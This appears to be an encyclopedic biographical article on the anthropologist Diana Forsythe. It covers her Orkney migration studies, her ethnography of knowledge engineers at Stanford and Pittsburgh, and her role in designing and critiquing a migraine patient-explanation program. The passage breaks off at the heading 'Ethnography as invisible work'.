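# Diana Forsythe, anthropologist of artificial intelligence and medical informatics

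## Training, European fieldwork and the move into an AI laboratory

Diana Elizabeth Forsythe (November 11, 1947 – August 14, 1997) was an American anthropologist who studied the people who build artificial intelligence and medical software. From 1987 to 1994 she worked in their laboratories, first at Stanford University and then at the University of Pittsburgh. In the essays collected in *Studying Those Who Study Us* (Stanford University Press, 2001), she examined what software designers assume about knowledge and about the people who will use their programs. Scholars in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies make scientific knowledge and technology, remember her chiefly for this work, which she began after more than ten years of research on other subjects in Europe.

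### Family and education

Both of Diana Forsythe's parents worked in computing. Her father, the mathematician George Forsythe, founded Stanford's Computer Science Department and chaired it from 1965 until his death in 1972. Her mother, Alexandra Illmer Forsythe, co-wrote *Computer Science: A First Course* (1969), by some accounts the first computer science textbook. Alexandra had started a doctorate in mathematics at Brown University alongside George, but left without finishing it after a dean who disapproved of women mathematicians cut her fellowship. Diana later wrote essays on her mother's career and on doing research in her parents' field.

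The fullest account of her education and career is Western Friend's *Diana Forsythe*, a memorial from the Quaker meeting in Palo Alto to which she belonged. Her family moved to Palo Alto in 1957, when she was nine. She went to Swarthmore College, as both her parents had, and took a BA in anthropology and sociology in 1969. She received a PhD in cultural anthropology and social demography from Cornell University in 1974. Social demography deals with how populations grow, shrink and move, and her first research subject, migration, drew on both fields. She then did postdoctoral research at universities in Cologne, Aberdeen, Oxford and Bielefeld.

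### City people on an Orkney island

Orkney is a group of 65 islands off the north coast of Scotland, about 20 of them inhabited. Its census population fell from 28,699 in 1901 to 17,077 in 1971. In the North Isles, the outlying group where Forsythe worked, it fell from 7,845 to 2,787. *Pragmatic and Romantic Incomers* (Wilson 1983), an Edinburgh doctoral thesis in anthropology, gives these figures and describes how middle-class people, most of them English, began to buy empty farmhouses and cottages and settle in Orkney in the late 1960s. Orkney had 485 English-born residents in 1971 and 1,456 at the next census.

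Islanders called the newcomers "incomers". Newcomers were also moving into other parts of rural Britain, while London lost more than a fifth of its population between 1966 and 1981. MacLeod and Payne (1994), who studied the Highland district of Coigach, argued that in some places the distinction between locals and incomers explains social relations at least as well as class, religion or gender does.

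Forsythe was early to study migration from the city to Orkney. Western Friend lists *Escape to Fulfillment* (1974), whose subtitle refers to the "future" of a small island, as the first of her three books, but it was almost certainly her unpublished dissertation. It bears the year of her doctorate, and Wilson noted that her later monograph, *Urban-Rural Migration, Change and Conflict in an Orkney Island Community* (1982), drew on her unpublished American PhD thesis. If so, she was on the island while the migration was still gathering pace. Orkney's population did not start to grow until 1973, and the island's future was still uncertain.

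Wilson described her subjects as romantically minded incomers, by which he meant people who had moved to escape the modern world and not to take up a job or land. He called her research an important source of ideas for his own chapter on such people, and he had few others to draw on, since Orkney had no established tradition of ethnographic study. (He described his own thesis as the first British one on the ethnography of Orkney. Hers, nine years older, was American.)

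Wilson's findings suggest what "change and conflict" could mean in that setting, though they cannot substitute for Forsythe's because his fieldwork, in 1977 and 1978, centered on the Mainland, the largest of the islands. Islanders had first hoped that the incomers would revive failing communities. Then house and land prices rose, and some of the would-be farmers quarreled with their neighbors over how to farm and soon left. Much of the trouble came from a misunderstanding about what each side admired. The incomers praised an ancient rural way of life, while the Orcadians wanted to catch up with the south and would have preferred to hear how modern they had become. One islander told Wilson of neighbors who had come from Manchester for peace and quiet, and who closed their curtains after work and watched television. Professional people in Kirkwall, the main town, based their unflattering picture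 of the typical incomer largely on the North Isles, the group that included Forsythe's island.

The 1982 monograph came out in a series from the North Sea Oil Panel of Britain's Social Science Research Council. Social scientists in the 1970s had expected oil workers to disrupt remote Scottish communities, and the panel supported research on rural life in the areas affected. Wilson went to Orkney to study oil but found that the terminal on the island of Flotta had made little difference to most people, who were more interested in their new English neighbors.

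Wilson also reported heated arguments over education between North Isles incomers and the Kirkwall authorities. Forsythe's next book was *The Rural Community and the Small School* (1983). Falling pupil numbers had put many small rural schools at risk. According to a written answer in the British Parliament (Hansard, 1984), a Scottish education authority needed the Secretary of State's consent to close a primary school if the school due to receive its pupils was five miles or more away, or ten miles for a secondary school. On a small island, the nearest alternative could also be a boat journey away.

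Her other European subject was German identity, which raises the question of who counts as belonging to a nation and who decides. Her Orkney work had raised the same question about a small island.

### Expert systems and the people who build them

Forsythe returned to Stanford in 1986 as a visiting scholar in anthropology. In 1987–88 she held a postdoctoral fellowship in the Knowledge Systems Laboratory, part of the department her father had founded. She began her fieldwork in artificial intelligence there and did much of the later work in Pittsburgh.

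The laboratory's business was expert systems. An expert system, also called a knowledge-based system, is a program that imitates a specialist's decisions by applying stored facts and rules. Programs that helped with decisions were nothing new. Fox, in *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering*, a tutorial from the Imperial Cancer Research Fund's laboratories in London, described how an older, statistical program for medical diagnosis works. It contains a table of probabilities, each for the chance that a given disease produces a given symptom, and a formula that turns a patient's symptoms into a probability for every possible diagnosis. The table records how strongly a symptom and a disease go together, but not what the connection is. An expert system contains statements instead. Some are facts, for example that leukemia is a kind of cancer, or that anemia is a side effect of chemotherapy.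 Others are rules. Here is an invented one:

*If the patient has a fever, and the tonsils are swollen, and there is no cough, then a streptococcal throat infection is likely.*

A separate part of the program, the inference engine, controls which rules apply and in what order. It can run forward from the data. When a doctor enters a fever, swollen tonsils and no cough, all the conditions match and the program adds "streptococcal infection likely" to its store of facts, which may trigger a rule about antibiotics. The engine can also run backward, starting with streptococcal infection as the conclusion to establish. It then finds the rule that leads there and prompts the doctor for any missing information, such as whether the patient has a cough.

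The order matters because rules can conflict. Fox gave the example of one rule that recommends an iron supplement for anemia and another that calls for further investigation when a patient has anemia and an enlarged spleen. A patient with both signs satisfies both rules, but iron might be quite wrong because the enlarged spleen may indicate a serious disease, so the more specific rule has to take precedence.

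Some systems also attach numbers to their conclusions to allow for doubt. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, had a rule for an organism that came from a blood culture and could grow with or without air. It concluded that the organism was "facultative" (able to live either way) with a certainty of 0.8, or "anaerobic" (living without air) with a certainty of 0.2. Bruce Buchanan, the computer scientist who led the group Forsythe joined, had worked on MYCIN.

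In Fox's view, the power of an expert system comes from the quality and completeness of its stored knowledge, and sophisticated machinery for applying that knowledge adds little. Supplying the knowledge was therefore the critical part of building a system. Knowledge engineers question specialists and encode their answers in a form that a program can use, a task called knowledge acquisition. By the 1980s a good deal of money depended on this work. The first companies devoted to knowledge engineering formed in 1981, and two years later Frederick Hayes-Roth, a prominent figure in the field, told a workshop on business applications that such systems equaled or even exceeded human experts at complex tasks. Fox was more guarded, calling the simpler ones "skill systems" because they did valuable routine work but had none of a human expert's flexibility.

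Knowledge acquisition assumes that if people can accurately describe how they solve a problem, someone can write a program to solve it. The invented throat rule shows the difficulty, because it is hard to specify how much swelling counts as swollen, though a doctor can usually tell by looking. The same doctor may also notice that a child seems sicker than their temperature would suggest, and act on it without ever mentioning it to an interviewer as a step in the diagnosis. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do but do not, or cannot, put into words. Knowledge engineers knew the problem well. When an expert got stuck explaining a procedure, one of their remedies was to ask what the expert would tell an assistant to do.

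### An anthropologist among the engineers

Anthropologists, like knowledge engineers, try to find out what people know, including what they have trouble saying. Some of their methods looked like a professional version of what knowledge engineers were improvising. These similarities were probably part of an anthropologist's appeal to a laboratory with this problem, though the two professions want different things from an interview.

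Anthropologists use ethnography, which combines long observation of a group with interviews and an interpretation of what its members take for granted. Much of it is participant observation, in which the researcher takes part in the group's daily life or work while studying it. This can mean living on an island through a winter and going to the harvest supper, or having a desk in a laboratory, sitting through meetings, and listening to how people talk about a program when it fails. A long stay matters because people often describe what they do as tidier than it is, and a visitor who comes for an afternoon mostly hears those descriptions.

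A knowledge engineer interviews a doctor to get statements that can run as rules in a program, and the interview has served its purpose once they work. An ethnographer treats the same statements as evidence about the speaker and the group, compares them with what she has watched people do, and is most interested in where the two differ. Forsythe used this method to study the knowledge engineers themselves. They described their programs' failures outside a narrow range as falling off the "knowledge cliff" and regarded them as a purely technical problem. Forsythe came to argue that the engineers' own unspoken assumptions were part of the cause.

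Unlike an ethnographer among Orkney farmers, who is plainly a visitor, Forsythe held a fellowship at Stanford in the laboratory she was observing. The man who ran the group was among the people she studied. Such a post gives a researcher access that an outsider would struggle to get, but she also has to keep working with the people she writes about, and they can read and respond to what she publishes.

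The arrangement continued after the fellowship ended. When Buchanan's group moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1988, Forsythe moved with it as a research scientist. She later became a research associate professor in both the computer science and anthropology departments, and she stayed in Pittsburgh until July 1994.

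## What she found among knowledge engineers at Stanford and Pittsburgh

In her first project at Stanford, the anthropological study of knowledge elicitation (ASKE), Forsythe looked at what happens when a knowledge engineer questions an expert. The engineer, usually a graduate student, sat face to face with the expert and slowly turned the expert's reasoning into rules. Forsythe observed this process and interviewed the engineers, and over the following years she extended the research to several academic laboratories.

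Forsythe published her first results with Buchanan, who ran the group she was studying. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan 1989) explained to engineers why anthropology was relevant to their work and gave examples of what went wrong in the interviews. Some problems came from interviewing technique. If a student asks, "So you check the temperature first?", a busy doctor may say yes and so agree to an order of steps that she doesn't follow. Training in how to ask questions could fix that. Other problems came from the engineers' conceptual approach and are harder to fix. A student who believes that expertise consists of rules will write down whatever sounds like a rule, however well he asks his questions.

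The subtitle of the joint paper, "some pitfalls and suggestions", reads as advice to colleagues. By 1993 Forsythe was writing alone, for readers in science and technology studies, and the engineers' ideas about knowledge had become her main subject. Her tone was also sharper, which may be due to the absence of her co-author, the change in readership, and the four more years she had spent in the laboratories.

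### Two ideas of knowledge

*Engineering Knowledge* (1993), published in *Social Studies of Science*, starts from the engineers' complaint that knowledge acquisition was slow and frustrating. They regarded it as simple in principle, a matter of moving knowledge from the expert to the program. They called it a bottleneck and blamed the face-to-face interview, so they tried to automate the task.

Stanford researchers had been working since the 1970s on ways for experts to correct a program without a programmer's help. Randall Davis, then a doctoral student there, wrote TEIRESIAS to let doctors do this with MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections. When a doctor thought MYCIN's conclusion was wrong, TEIRESIAS took the doctor back through the rules that had produced it, helped find the faulty or missing rule, and accepted a correction in a restricted form of English.

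Forsythe thought the engineers had misdescribed knowledge acquisition, which she saw as interpretation and translation. A doctor explaining a case chooses what to mention to that particular listener. The student has to work out what the doctor meant, and then how to express it as an if-then rule. Another student might well get different rules from the same conversation. If she was right, automation would move the interpretation to an earlier stage rather than remove it, because a programmer would still have to decide what the software will ask and what form an answer can take.

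This disagreement rested on two ideas of what knowledge is, which Forsythe contrasted point by point. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy's student essay for an MIT course on the history of computing, lists seven contrasts, some of which overlap. The engineers considered the meaning of "knowledge" almost obvious, while social scientists find it very hard to define. To the engineers, knowledge was something a person either had or lacked, so an expert had it and a novice did not. They thought that it was all in the expert's head, that the expert reasoned with it by formal rules, much as the program would, and that it was valid everywhere.

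Social scientists think much knowledge lies outside any one person's head, in the way people organize their work and in what a group takes for granted. A hospital doctor's competence depends partly on knowing which nurse's worry to take seriously and how long the laboratory takes on a Sunday. The nurse and the laboratory staff hold some of that knowledge, and much of it would be useless in another hospital. Social scientists also doubt that all people reason by the same logic. Where a doctor trained and whom she works with may affect what she considers a good enough reason to operate or to wait.

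The two groups also differed over how to find out what someone knows. In an interview, experts can describe only what they are aware of knowing, so the engineers missed much tacit knowledge. They also tended to ignore social and common-sense knowledge. The engineers took experts' descriptions of their own practice more or less at face value, whereas an ethnographer would have checked them against observation.

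According to Roy, most expert systems drew on a single expert, whom the builders treated as representative of the whole field. One example is PUFF, an earlier Stanford program that interpreted lung-function tests. At one stage, all its knowledge about diagnosis consisted of 55 rules. These were the partly public, partly private knowledge of one lung physiologist at a medical center, with whom engineers had worked intensively to extract and polish them, and no medical textbook recorded them.

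A program of this kind could go wrong somewhere else. Suppose the expert sincerely tells the engineer, "I repeat any borderline test," but in fact repeats a test only when the technician mentions that the patient wasn't blowing hard enough. The engineer writes a rule about borderline results that leaves out the technician's remark. At a second hospital, where technicians make no such remarks or make them to someone else, the program orders needless repeats and accepts bad readings that happen to fall in the normal range, even though the engineer has correctly coded what the expert said.

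PUFF did well and went into routine use at the physiologist's hospital. Its task was narrow, and most of its input was numbers from a machine. Forsythe's criticism applies more strongly to programs that depend on what someone sees, hears or happens to know about a patient.

### What counted as work

Forsythe next asked what the engineers left out when they described their jobs. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reported that they used the word "work" selectively, to mean building systems by solving problems and writing code. They tended not to count meetings, email, teaching or keeping the laboratory running, so a researcher could be busy all day and feel that no work had got done.

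She called such omissions deletions, meaning things that a group's account of its work or knowledge systematically leaves out. One person forgetting to mention a meeting does not count. But if everyone in a laboratory leaves out the same kinds of activity, and most of these involve dealing with other people, the pattern is evidence of what the group values.

Forsythe connected the engineers' office vocabulary to the software they built. They overlooked the same kinds of work in other people's jobs as in their own. If they did not regard talking to colleagues as part of their own work, they were unlikely to ask a doctor about the phone call she made before settling on a diagnosis. They would ask instead how she reasoned from the symptoms. The call and whatever she learned from it would then be missing from the knowledge base, and the program would fail in a real clinic, where cases do not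 arrive as tidy lists of symptoms.

This was her explanation of the "knowledge cliff". Most engineers looked for a technical remedy, and the obvious one was to add more knowledge. Builders of early medical systems knew that their programs lacked some of what a physician knew, but they assumed that the rest consisted of more rules. The most ambitious attempt to supply them was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to encode common sense by hand, one statement at a time. If Forsythe was right, making Cyc bigger won't be enough to remove the cliff, because the people who write the statements will go on leaving out whatever they do not notice or do not think of as knowledge.

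Forsythe's evidence that engineers described their work differently from how they did it is much stronger than her evidence that this habit made their programs fail. She spent years watching them work and hearing them describe it, so she could observe both the gap and how the same habit shaped their interviews with experts. Measuring how much the habit contributed to a program's failure would require building two systems for the same task, one using ordinary interviews and one with the help of long observation, and comparing how they performed in use. She claimed only that the builders' assumptions were part of the cause.

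*Artificial Intelligence Invents Itself*, another essay from this research, deals with collective identity and boundary maintenance, the ways a group marks who belongs and who does not. Anthropologists had developed the idea largely to explain ethnic groups, and Forsythe had spent years studying German identity and incomers to Orkney. Here she applied it to a young scientific discipline that was still settling what counted as artificial intelligence. A shared sense of what "real work" is can also mark who belongs. If writing code is real work, it is doubtful whether people who mainly talk to other people, including anthropologists, belong.

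### Why clinicians left the programs alone

Many medical programs performed well in tests and then went unused. No hospital ever adopted MYCIN, the best-known example, for routine care, even though eight outside specialists in a blind evaluation rated its advice on ten meningitis cases at least as highly as that of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty.

When clinicians did not use such systems, the builders often said that the clinicians resisted computers or failed to see what the programs could do for them. One estimate in the medical informatics literature was that more than half of medical information systems fail because users and staff resist them, even though the systems are technologically sound. This wording assumes that a system can be sound even if its intended users will not use it.

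Forsythe examined this habit of explanation in *Blaming the User in Medical Informatics: The Cultural Nature of Scientific Practice* (1992). She argued that the builders' own culture helped to produce the programs that clinicians did not use. The builders judged a system by its technical performance. They treated its fit with the ward, with its interruptions and division of labor, as a separate matter that came up after the design was finished, usually as a problem of "acceptance".

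Builders who attributed doctors' reluctance to a fear of computers could miss practical reasons for it. A MYCIN consultation could take half an hour because the doctor had to type in the patient's details in answer to the program's questions. A doctor might be unwilling to take that time without having any fear of computers. Clinicians don't always judge new tools well, and some surely did dislike computers. But resistance is a poor explanation until somebody has watched what using the program would involve, and few builders had done so. Forsythe soon had a chance to try this herself, on a system for migraine patients.

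### Fleck's response

In 1994 James Fleck, a sociologist of technology at Edinburgh who had also studied the development of artificial intelligence, published *Knowing Engineers?*, a response to *Engineering Knowledge*, in the same journal. Forsythe replied with *STS (Re)constructs Anthropology*, using the title to complain that her own field, science and technology studies (STS), had remade anthropology to suit itself. By then the quarrel was at least as much about how to study engineers as about expert systems. An AcaWiki summary of Forsythe's essay collection describes the exchange as especially illuminating because she comes across in it as an openly critical scholar. According to the summary, a reader could understandably think that Fleck's claims about her writing drove her to the work in the later chapters.

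Since the 1970s, sociologists of science, many of them at Edinburgh, had held that scholars should explain the beliefs they share in the same way as the beliefs they reject. *Engineering Knowledge* doesn't obviously do this. It treats the engineers' idea of knowledge as the product of a particular culture, but uses the social scientists' idea, which is just as much a product of culture, as the standard of comparison. By that standard, the engineers were bound to fall short. They could also fairly have objected that they were trying to build a working program, not a theory of knowledge, and that every engineer simplifies, as a bridge designer does when treating a beam as a line, without being confused about what a beam is.

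In Forsythe's defense, an anthropologist who reported only the engineers' view of themselves would repeat their deletions. She also did not object to simplification as such. Bridge designers also simplify, but they know roughly what they have ignored and allow a margin for it. The engineers she described could not do this because they did not think of what they had left out as knowledge, and so did not know they had omitted it. This defense works only if the omissions did damage, which is again a question about the knowledge cliff and the comparison that nobody had run.

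### Had the engineers already seen the problem?

Another objection is that Forsythe mistook the views of the people around her for those of the whole field. Roy makes it using *What Is a Knowledge Representation?*, which Randall Davis, who wrote TEIRESIAS, published with Howard Shrobe and Peter Szolovits in 1993, the same year as *Engineering Knowledge*. A knowledge representation is the form in which a program stores what it has to reason about, such as a set of rules. Davis and colleagues described it as a surrogate, a stand-in inside the program for things in the world. No surrogate is completely accurate, so a program that reasons about one will sometimes reach false conclusions even if its reasoning is faultless. They also argued that choosing a representation means committing to a view of what matters. A program that represents diagnosis as rules linking symptoms to diseases draws attention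 to those links and away from other things.

This is very different from the idea that knowledge is obvious and only needs to be transferred. Roy suggests that Forsythe's informants had a narrow idea of knowledge because they had a narrow tool. If a system accepts only formal rules, the people who enter knowledge into it will come to think of knowledge as formal rules. That is plausible, and it would shift some of the blame from the engineers' culture to the software they had inherited, though other engineers had designed that software.

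Specialists in knowledge acquisition also had doubts, some of them in print before Forsythe's. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the available techniques, complained that system builders tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' own claims about how they solve problems, a criticism very close to Forsythe's point about interviews. The review recommended choosing techniques to suit the task, the expert and the knowledge engineer, and it described the job as building a conceptual model of the expert's reasoning. In *Contemporary Knowledge Engineering and Cognition* (Schmalhofer, Strube and Wetter), the proceedings of a workshop at Kaiserslautern in February 1991, knowledge engineers reported a change of paradigm in their field, away from the belief that one can simply extract expertise. Many now spoke of modeling knowledge together with the expert instead of transferring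 it.

So *Engineering Knowledge* is more reliable as an account of the laboratories Forsythe knew, where she had begun observing six years earlier, than as a portrait of everyone in artificial intelligence in 1993. The specialists had also moved only partway toward her position. They agreed that an engineer interprets what an expert says, but an engineer who builds a model with one expert in an interview room can still miss the part played by technicians, nurses and telephone calls. Even a thoughtful article about representation is weak evidence of how a graduate student works with a doctor who has twenty minutes to spare, and Forsythe had observed that kind of work directly.

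## Her part in designing medical software in Pittsburgh

In Pittsburgh Forsythe joined design teams as their anthropologist, and her colleagues based their software partly on what she observed. One project, on the questions that come up while doctors look after patients, led to *Expanding the Concept of Medical Information* (1992), which she wrote with Buchanan and two physicians, Jerome Osheroff and Randolph Miller.

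### Doctors' questions

The team had Forsythe listen to doctors at work because a questionnaire would have missed the same things as the engineers' interviews with experts. She followed residents' work rounds, rounds with senior physicians, the morning report and the interns' clinic on a university's general medicine service, and noted each time someone expressed a need for information. Some of these needs were not phrased as questions. To take an invented example, a resident might express one by remarking that she never saw the potassium result come back.

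A companion paper, *Physicians' information needs* (1991), reports that 24 physicians and medical students made 519 requests for information in 17 hours of clinical activity while caring for about 90 patients, roughly one request every two minutes. The researchers set aside 65 requests that were not strictly clinical and classified the other 454, of which 337 concerned a patient's care. A medical record could have supplied the answer to 175 of these. A library, a textbook, a journal or MEDLINE, the index of medical articles, might have answered 77. Another 88 required someone to combine facts about the patient with medical knowledge.

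Designers who equated medical information with published knowledge would therefore have addressed less than a quarter of the patient-care questions. Forsythe and her co-authors wanted a wider definition. They distinguished the formal, universal knowledge that physicians learn in training from the informal, specific knowledge that people pick up through experience, and counted both as information. The companion paper also distinguished needs that doctors recognize from needs they do not. An observer might notice the unrecognized needs, but doctors could not report them in a survey.

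The proportions come from one teaching service and might be different in a country practice. A senior doctor on teaching rounds may also ask a question to test a student. But even if the true share of questions about the patient's own record were much lower than half, a library program that ignored them would leave a large need unmet.

### Evaluating medical systems

Forsythe and Buchanan had meanwhile argued, in *Broadening Our Approach to Evaluating Medical Information Systems* (1991), that the usual model for evaluating medical programs, the controlled clinical trial, was too narrow. In such a trial, researchers choose an outcome in advance, such as diagnostic accuracy, and compare doctors who have the program with doctors who don't.

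That design works well for a drug, which takes effect once the patient has swallowed it, but a program has an effect only through what people do with it. If the doctors in a trial quietly stop using the program after a week, the trial will show no benefit, and nobody will be able to tell from the figures alone whether the advice was poor or the terminal was too far away. A trial also misses any consequence that nobody thought to measure. Forsythe and Buchanan saw a place for ethnographic methods in evaluating software as well as in designing it.

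The argument supports adding observation to trials, but it would be a weak case for replacing them. Watching people use a program can explain why they like it or ignore it, but cannot show that patients do better than they would have without it. The migraine project, the largest test of Forsythe's methods in design, ran into this difficulty.

### What people with migraine wanted to know

The Pittsburgh team set out to build a program for patients at a time when most medical software was for doctors and nurses. It would take a patient's headache history before the visit to the neurologist and explain the diagnosis and treatment afterwards. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) reported on the project's first phase. Forsythe was the third of its six authors, who also included Gordon Banks, a neurologist,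 and Johanna Moore, a computer scientist who worked on programs that generate explanations.

Migraine was a sensible choice because no laboratory test distinguishes it from other common headaches, so the diagnosis depends mainly on what the patient tells the doctor. About half of patients get too little relief from the first treatment, and finding a better one can take many visits. Yet information in a consultation flows mostly from patient to doctor. Buchanan and colleagues cited a study by the sociologist Candace West of 21 medical conversations, in which physicians asked 91 percent of the 771 questions.

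Forsythe led the fieldwork, with help from Myra Brostoff and Nancy Bee. By the time of the 1995 paper, they had spent 70 hours observing visits at seven neurology-related sites in the Pittsburgh area. They had watched 78 patients, 29 of whom had headaches, meet with 22 doctors, medical students and other staff, and had taped 36 of the encounters. Because patients might not tell a doctor everything they wanted to know, they also interviewed eight women and four men with migraine for about an hour each, away from the clinic.

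The team had at first assumed that patients knew little about their condition and would mainly want textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the nature and side effects of the drugs. Neurologists had confirmed both assumptions, and the team planned a conventional tutoring program because of the first. The fieldwork contradicted both. People with migraine typically knew a great deal about it from living with it, but they needed help applying medical knowledge to their own lives. The team's task was therefore closer to helping two knowledgeable people talk to each other than to teaching a beginner.

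From the visits and interviews the fieldworkers compiled 166 things that sufferers had wanted to know, some in the speakers' own words and some rephrased as questions. The team ranked the main concerns roughly as follows:

1. Is this something major, such as a stroke or a brain tumor?
2. How does it fit with what I know about my body and my life, for example my eating habits or menstrual cycle?
3. What will I have to do about it, and will it affect my work or my driving?
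4. Why is this happening to me?
5. What is a migraine anyway, and how does my drug work?

The subjects neurologists had expected to matter most came last. Patients seldom told their doctors about the fear at the top of the list, so the team decided that the program should address it for every user. General knowledge did not permanently end the fear. Several people said in interviews that they had obviously survived every attack so far, but the pain of a severe one still made them afraid that it would kill them.

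The recordings also helped with wording. Neurologists sort migraine drugs into prophylactic (to prevent attacks), abortive (to stop an attack that has started) and analgesic (to relieve pain). Patients generally did not use these terms, so they would have had trouble searching a menu that did.

A dozen long interviews are enough to show that a fear exists and that people keep it from their doctors, particularly when observation of the doctors' visits supports this. They are weak evidence for a ranking, and even weaker evidence for the team's hypothesis that every migraine sufferer has a similar one. The team was still analyzing the transcripts when it presented this hypothesis.

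### How the program explained migraine

The history-taking part had 26 modules and 104 possible questions. A patient typically saw about 50, because many questions appeared only after a particular answer to an earlier one. Patients ticked boxes with a mouse and clicked on a drawing of a head to show where the pain was. The program condensed the answers into a short summary for the doctor and stored them as a "patient model", a description of that patient for the explanation part to use. After the examination, the doctor or another staff member entered the diagnosis and prescriptions.

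The explanation part then composed an information sheet rather than simply retrieving a leaflet. It started from a goal, such as giving the patient evidence for the diagnosis, and searched a library of "operators", each a recipe for achieving one kind of goal. Each operator had conditions, which the program checked against its medical knowledge and the patient model, and steps, which became smaller goals. The program repeated this until every remaining goal was a simple act of informing or recommending, and a template turned each of those into English. *Generating Patient-Specific Interactive Natural Language Explanations* (Carenini, Mittal and Moore, 1994) reports about 280 operators.

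The 1995 paper follows the process for "Camphor", a 36-year-old woman whose visit the fieldworkers had observed. She had not used the program herself, so the team entered her answers from the transcript. The operator for supporting a migraine diagnosis had the program list the typical symptoms, match them with the ones Camphor had reported, and finish with heredity. Her sheet listed the similar severe headaches of her father, brother and daughter as a further sign that she had migraine.

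Camphor could then click on a phrase and choose from a menu of questions about it. Suppose she clicked on "migraine" and asked whether she would have it all her life. The sheet already mentioned improvement after menopause. The program kept a record of the goals it had pursued, so it would detect that it had covered this one and select a longer operator. The new answer referred back to the earlier remark and added that attacks often become less frequent with age in both men and women.

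Patients could not type their own questions, because no program of the time could reliably interpret free English and the designers wanted to limit people to questions their program could answer. The menus drew on questions from the fieldwork, so they restricted patients less than a list invented by the programmers would have.

### "New Bottles, Old Wine"

In 1996 Forsythe published her own assessment of the project, *New Bottles, Old Wine*, whose subtitle refers to "hidden cultural assumptions" in an explanation system for migraine sufferers. She argued that, despite the fieldwork, a system meant to serve patients had incorporated the assumptions of designers and physicians. This criticism was more awkward to make than her earlier ones because she had led that fieldwork and had co-authored the team's main paper only a year before.

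Much in the team's own publications supports her. Patients supplied the questions, but the program's specific knowledge of migraine came from a medical expert, textbooks and literature written for patients. The 1995 paper calls the methods used to gather it traditional knowledge acquisition techniques, and Forsythe had spent years documenting what those methods left out. People with migraine had turned out to know a lot about their condition, but their knowledge had no comparable route into the program's store of medical facts. Fieldwork did influence the program's explanations, since some operators followed explanations that the fieldworkers had recorded or written, though the recorded ones came mostly from doctors.

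The goals themselves favored the doctor's view. One example in the paper is to make the hearer believe that the diagnosis is migraine. Camphor's sheet raised the fear of a tumor or stroke in its second paragraph and continued: "Do not worry. You were diagnosed as suffering from migraine." The first reason it gave a frightened patient was therefore that a doctor had made a diagnosis, though the same paper quotes the neurologist Oliver Sacks on how often doctors misdiagnose headaches. The sheet then mentioned her normal physical examination, which is a better reason. When Camphor asked whether she would have migraine all her life, the program internally labeled its goal as alleviating her fears.

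Carenini and colleagues meant the software to address noncompliance, patients' failure to follow prescribed treatment, by offering better explanations. A person with migraine might have chosen a different problem, perhaps doctors who don't listen or drugs that don't work. Observing patients could improve a program designed around compliance, but could not by itself change the program's purpose.

The builders gave their side in a later paper, *Designing computer-based frameworks that facilitate doctor–patient collaboration* (Buchanan, Carenini and colleagues, 1998). Forsythe was not an author, but the paper credits her with the ethnographic studies and patient surveys. The builders held that the system must not contradict the physician, because that would undermine patients' confidence in their diagnosis and treatment. The system therefore presented the physician's view first. Patients could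 then explore alternative treatments, or symptoms that might suggest something other than migraine.

This position is reasonable, because a program that has only ticked boxes to go on should not overrule a neurologist, and a patient who abandons a useful drug because of it could come to harm. Putting the doctor's view first was thus a deliberate choice by 1998, whereas Forsythe had complained about unnoticed assumptions. But this defense answers only part of her criticism, since a program can avoid contradicting the doctor and still include what other sufferers have learned about living with migraine. The 1998 paper calls the relationship between patient and program a mutual collaboration, and in the same sentence describes the program as trying to "best achieve the physician's goals".

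Because of the fieldwork, the team dropped the tutoring program and addressed fears that patients had kept to themselves. The work may also have changed a doctor's behavior. Buchanan and colleagues reported in 1998 that a clinician on the team began to raise the subject of tumors with later patients after learning how many users had questions about them. Some people who worked on such systems did not regard the remaining difficulties as technical. *Educating Migraine Patients Through On-Line Generation of Medical Explanations* described the problems of using this technology in a clinic as linguistic, psychological and socio-cultural.

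### What the evaluations measured

Sixteen people with headaches tried both parts of the program. Three of them, all women who had answered an advertisement, used it around an appointment with a neurologist. The other 13 saw no neurologist. An interviewer sat beside each person during the session and asked a fixed set of questions afterwards.

All 16 people liked the explanation program and thought it worth the trouble. Fifteen had learned something new, and 12 had learned something they would not have asked their doctor. One person read for three hours. A woman who had given up on getting enough information about her headaches said the program had changed her life. Fifteen people found the information useful, but only nine thought it would help them manage their headaches better, and the team could not yet explain the difference. Half had come across something confusing or inappropriate,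 which the team attributed mostly to wording. The main complaint was that the program lacked information about the particular drugs people were taking.

Both the 1994 and 1995 papers acknowledged that these were patients' perceptions, not outcomes. There was also no comparison group. People who volunteer to try a program and then discuss it with someone from the project are likely to be kind about it, and an hour with a good printed leaflet and an attentive interviewer might have pleased them nearly as much. To find out whether the program reduced headaches or helped people keep to a treatment, the team would have needed something like a controlled trial, a method whose limits Forsythe and Buchanan had pointed out in 1991.

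By 1998 the builders had gone further, concluding from their observations of 16 patients, apparently the same 16, that both doctors and patients "benefit greatly" from such a system. The evidence that doctors benefit is particularly thin. Only three of the participants in the original studies saw a neurologist, who did not look at the program's summary until after the examination so that the team could compare the two histories. The clinician who began to talk about tumors is a single, though real, example of a benefit.

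These results do little to answer Forsythe's criticism. Patients can be delighted with a clear account of the doctor's view without knowing what a different program might have included, and a program that was good at reassurance would probably satisfy them. The builders also compared the menus with the questions collected in the fieldwork and found that the menus covered most of the important issues. This was a useful check on the questions, but it did not test whose knowledge had gone into the answers.

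The interviewer asked people whether the doctor needed to know anything about their headaches that the computer had not asked. Ten could think of nothing, but six could think of something, even after an average of 44 questions. The published results do not include what the six wanted to add.

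## San Francisco, her death and the posthumous book

Forsythe left Pittsburgh in July 1994 to become an adjunct associate professor in the medical anthropology program at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). For the first two years she was also a visiting scholar at Stanford, in the program in science, technology and society and then, in 1995–96, at the Center for Biomedical Ethics. According to Western Friend, her research at UCSF covered information needs in medicine, medical software, the role of social science in designing technology, and women's issues in technology.

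Her main posts were now outside computer science. Much of her late writing is about the conditions of her earlier work, including who is competent to do ethnography and what an anthropologist owes to informants who also employ her.

### Ethnography as invisible work

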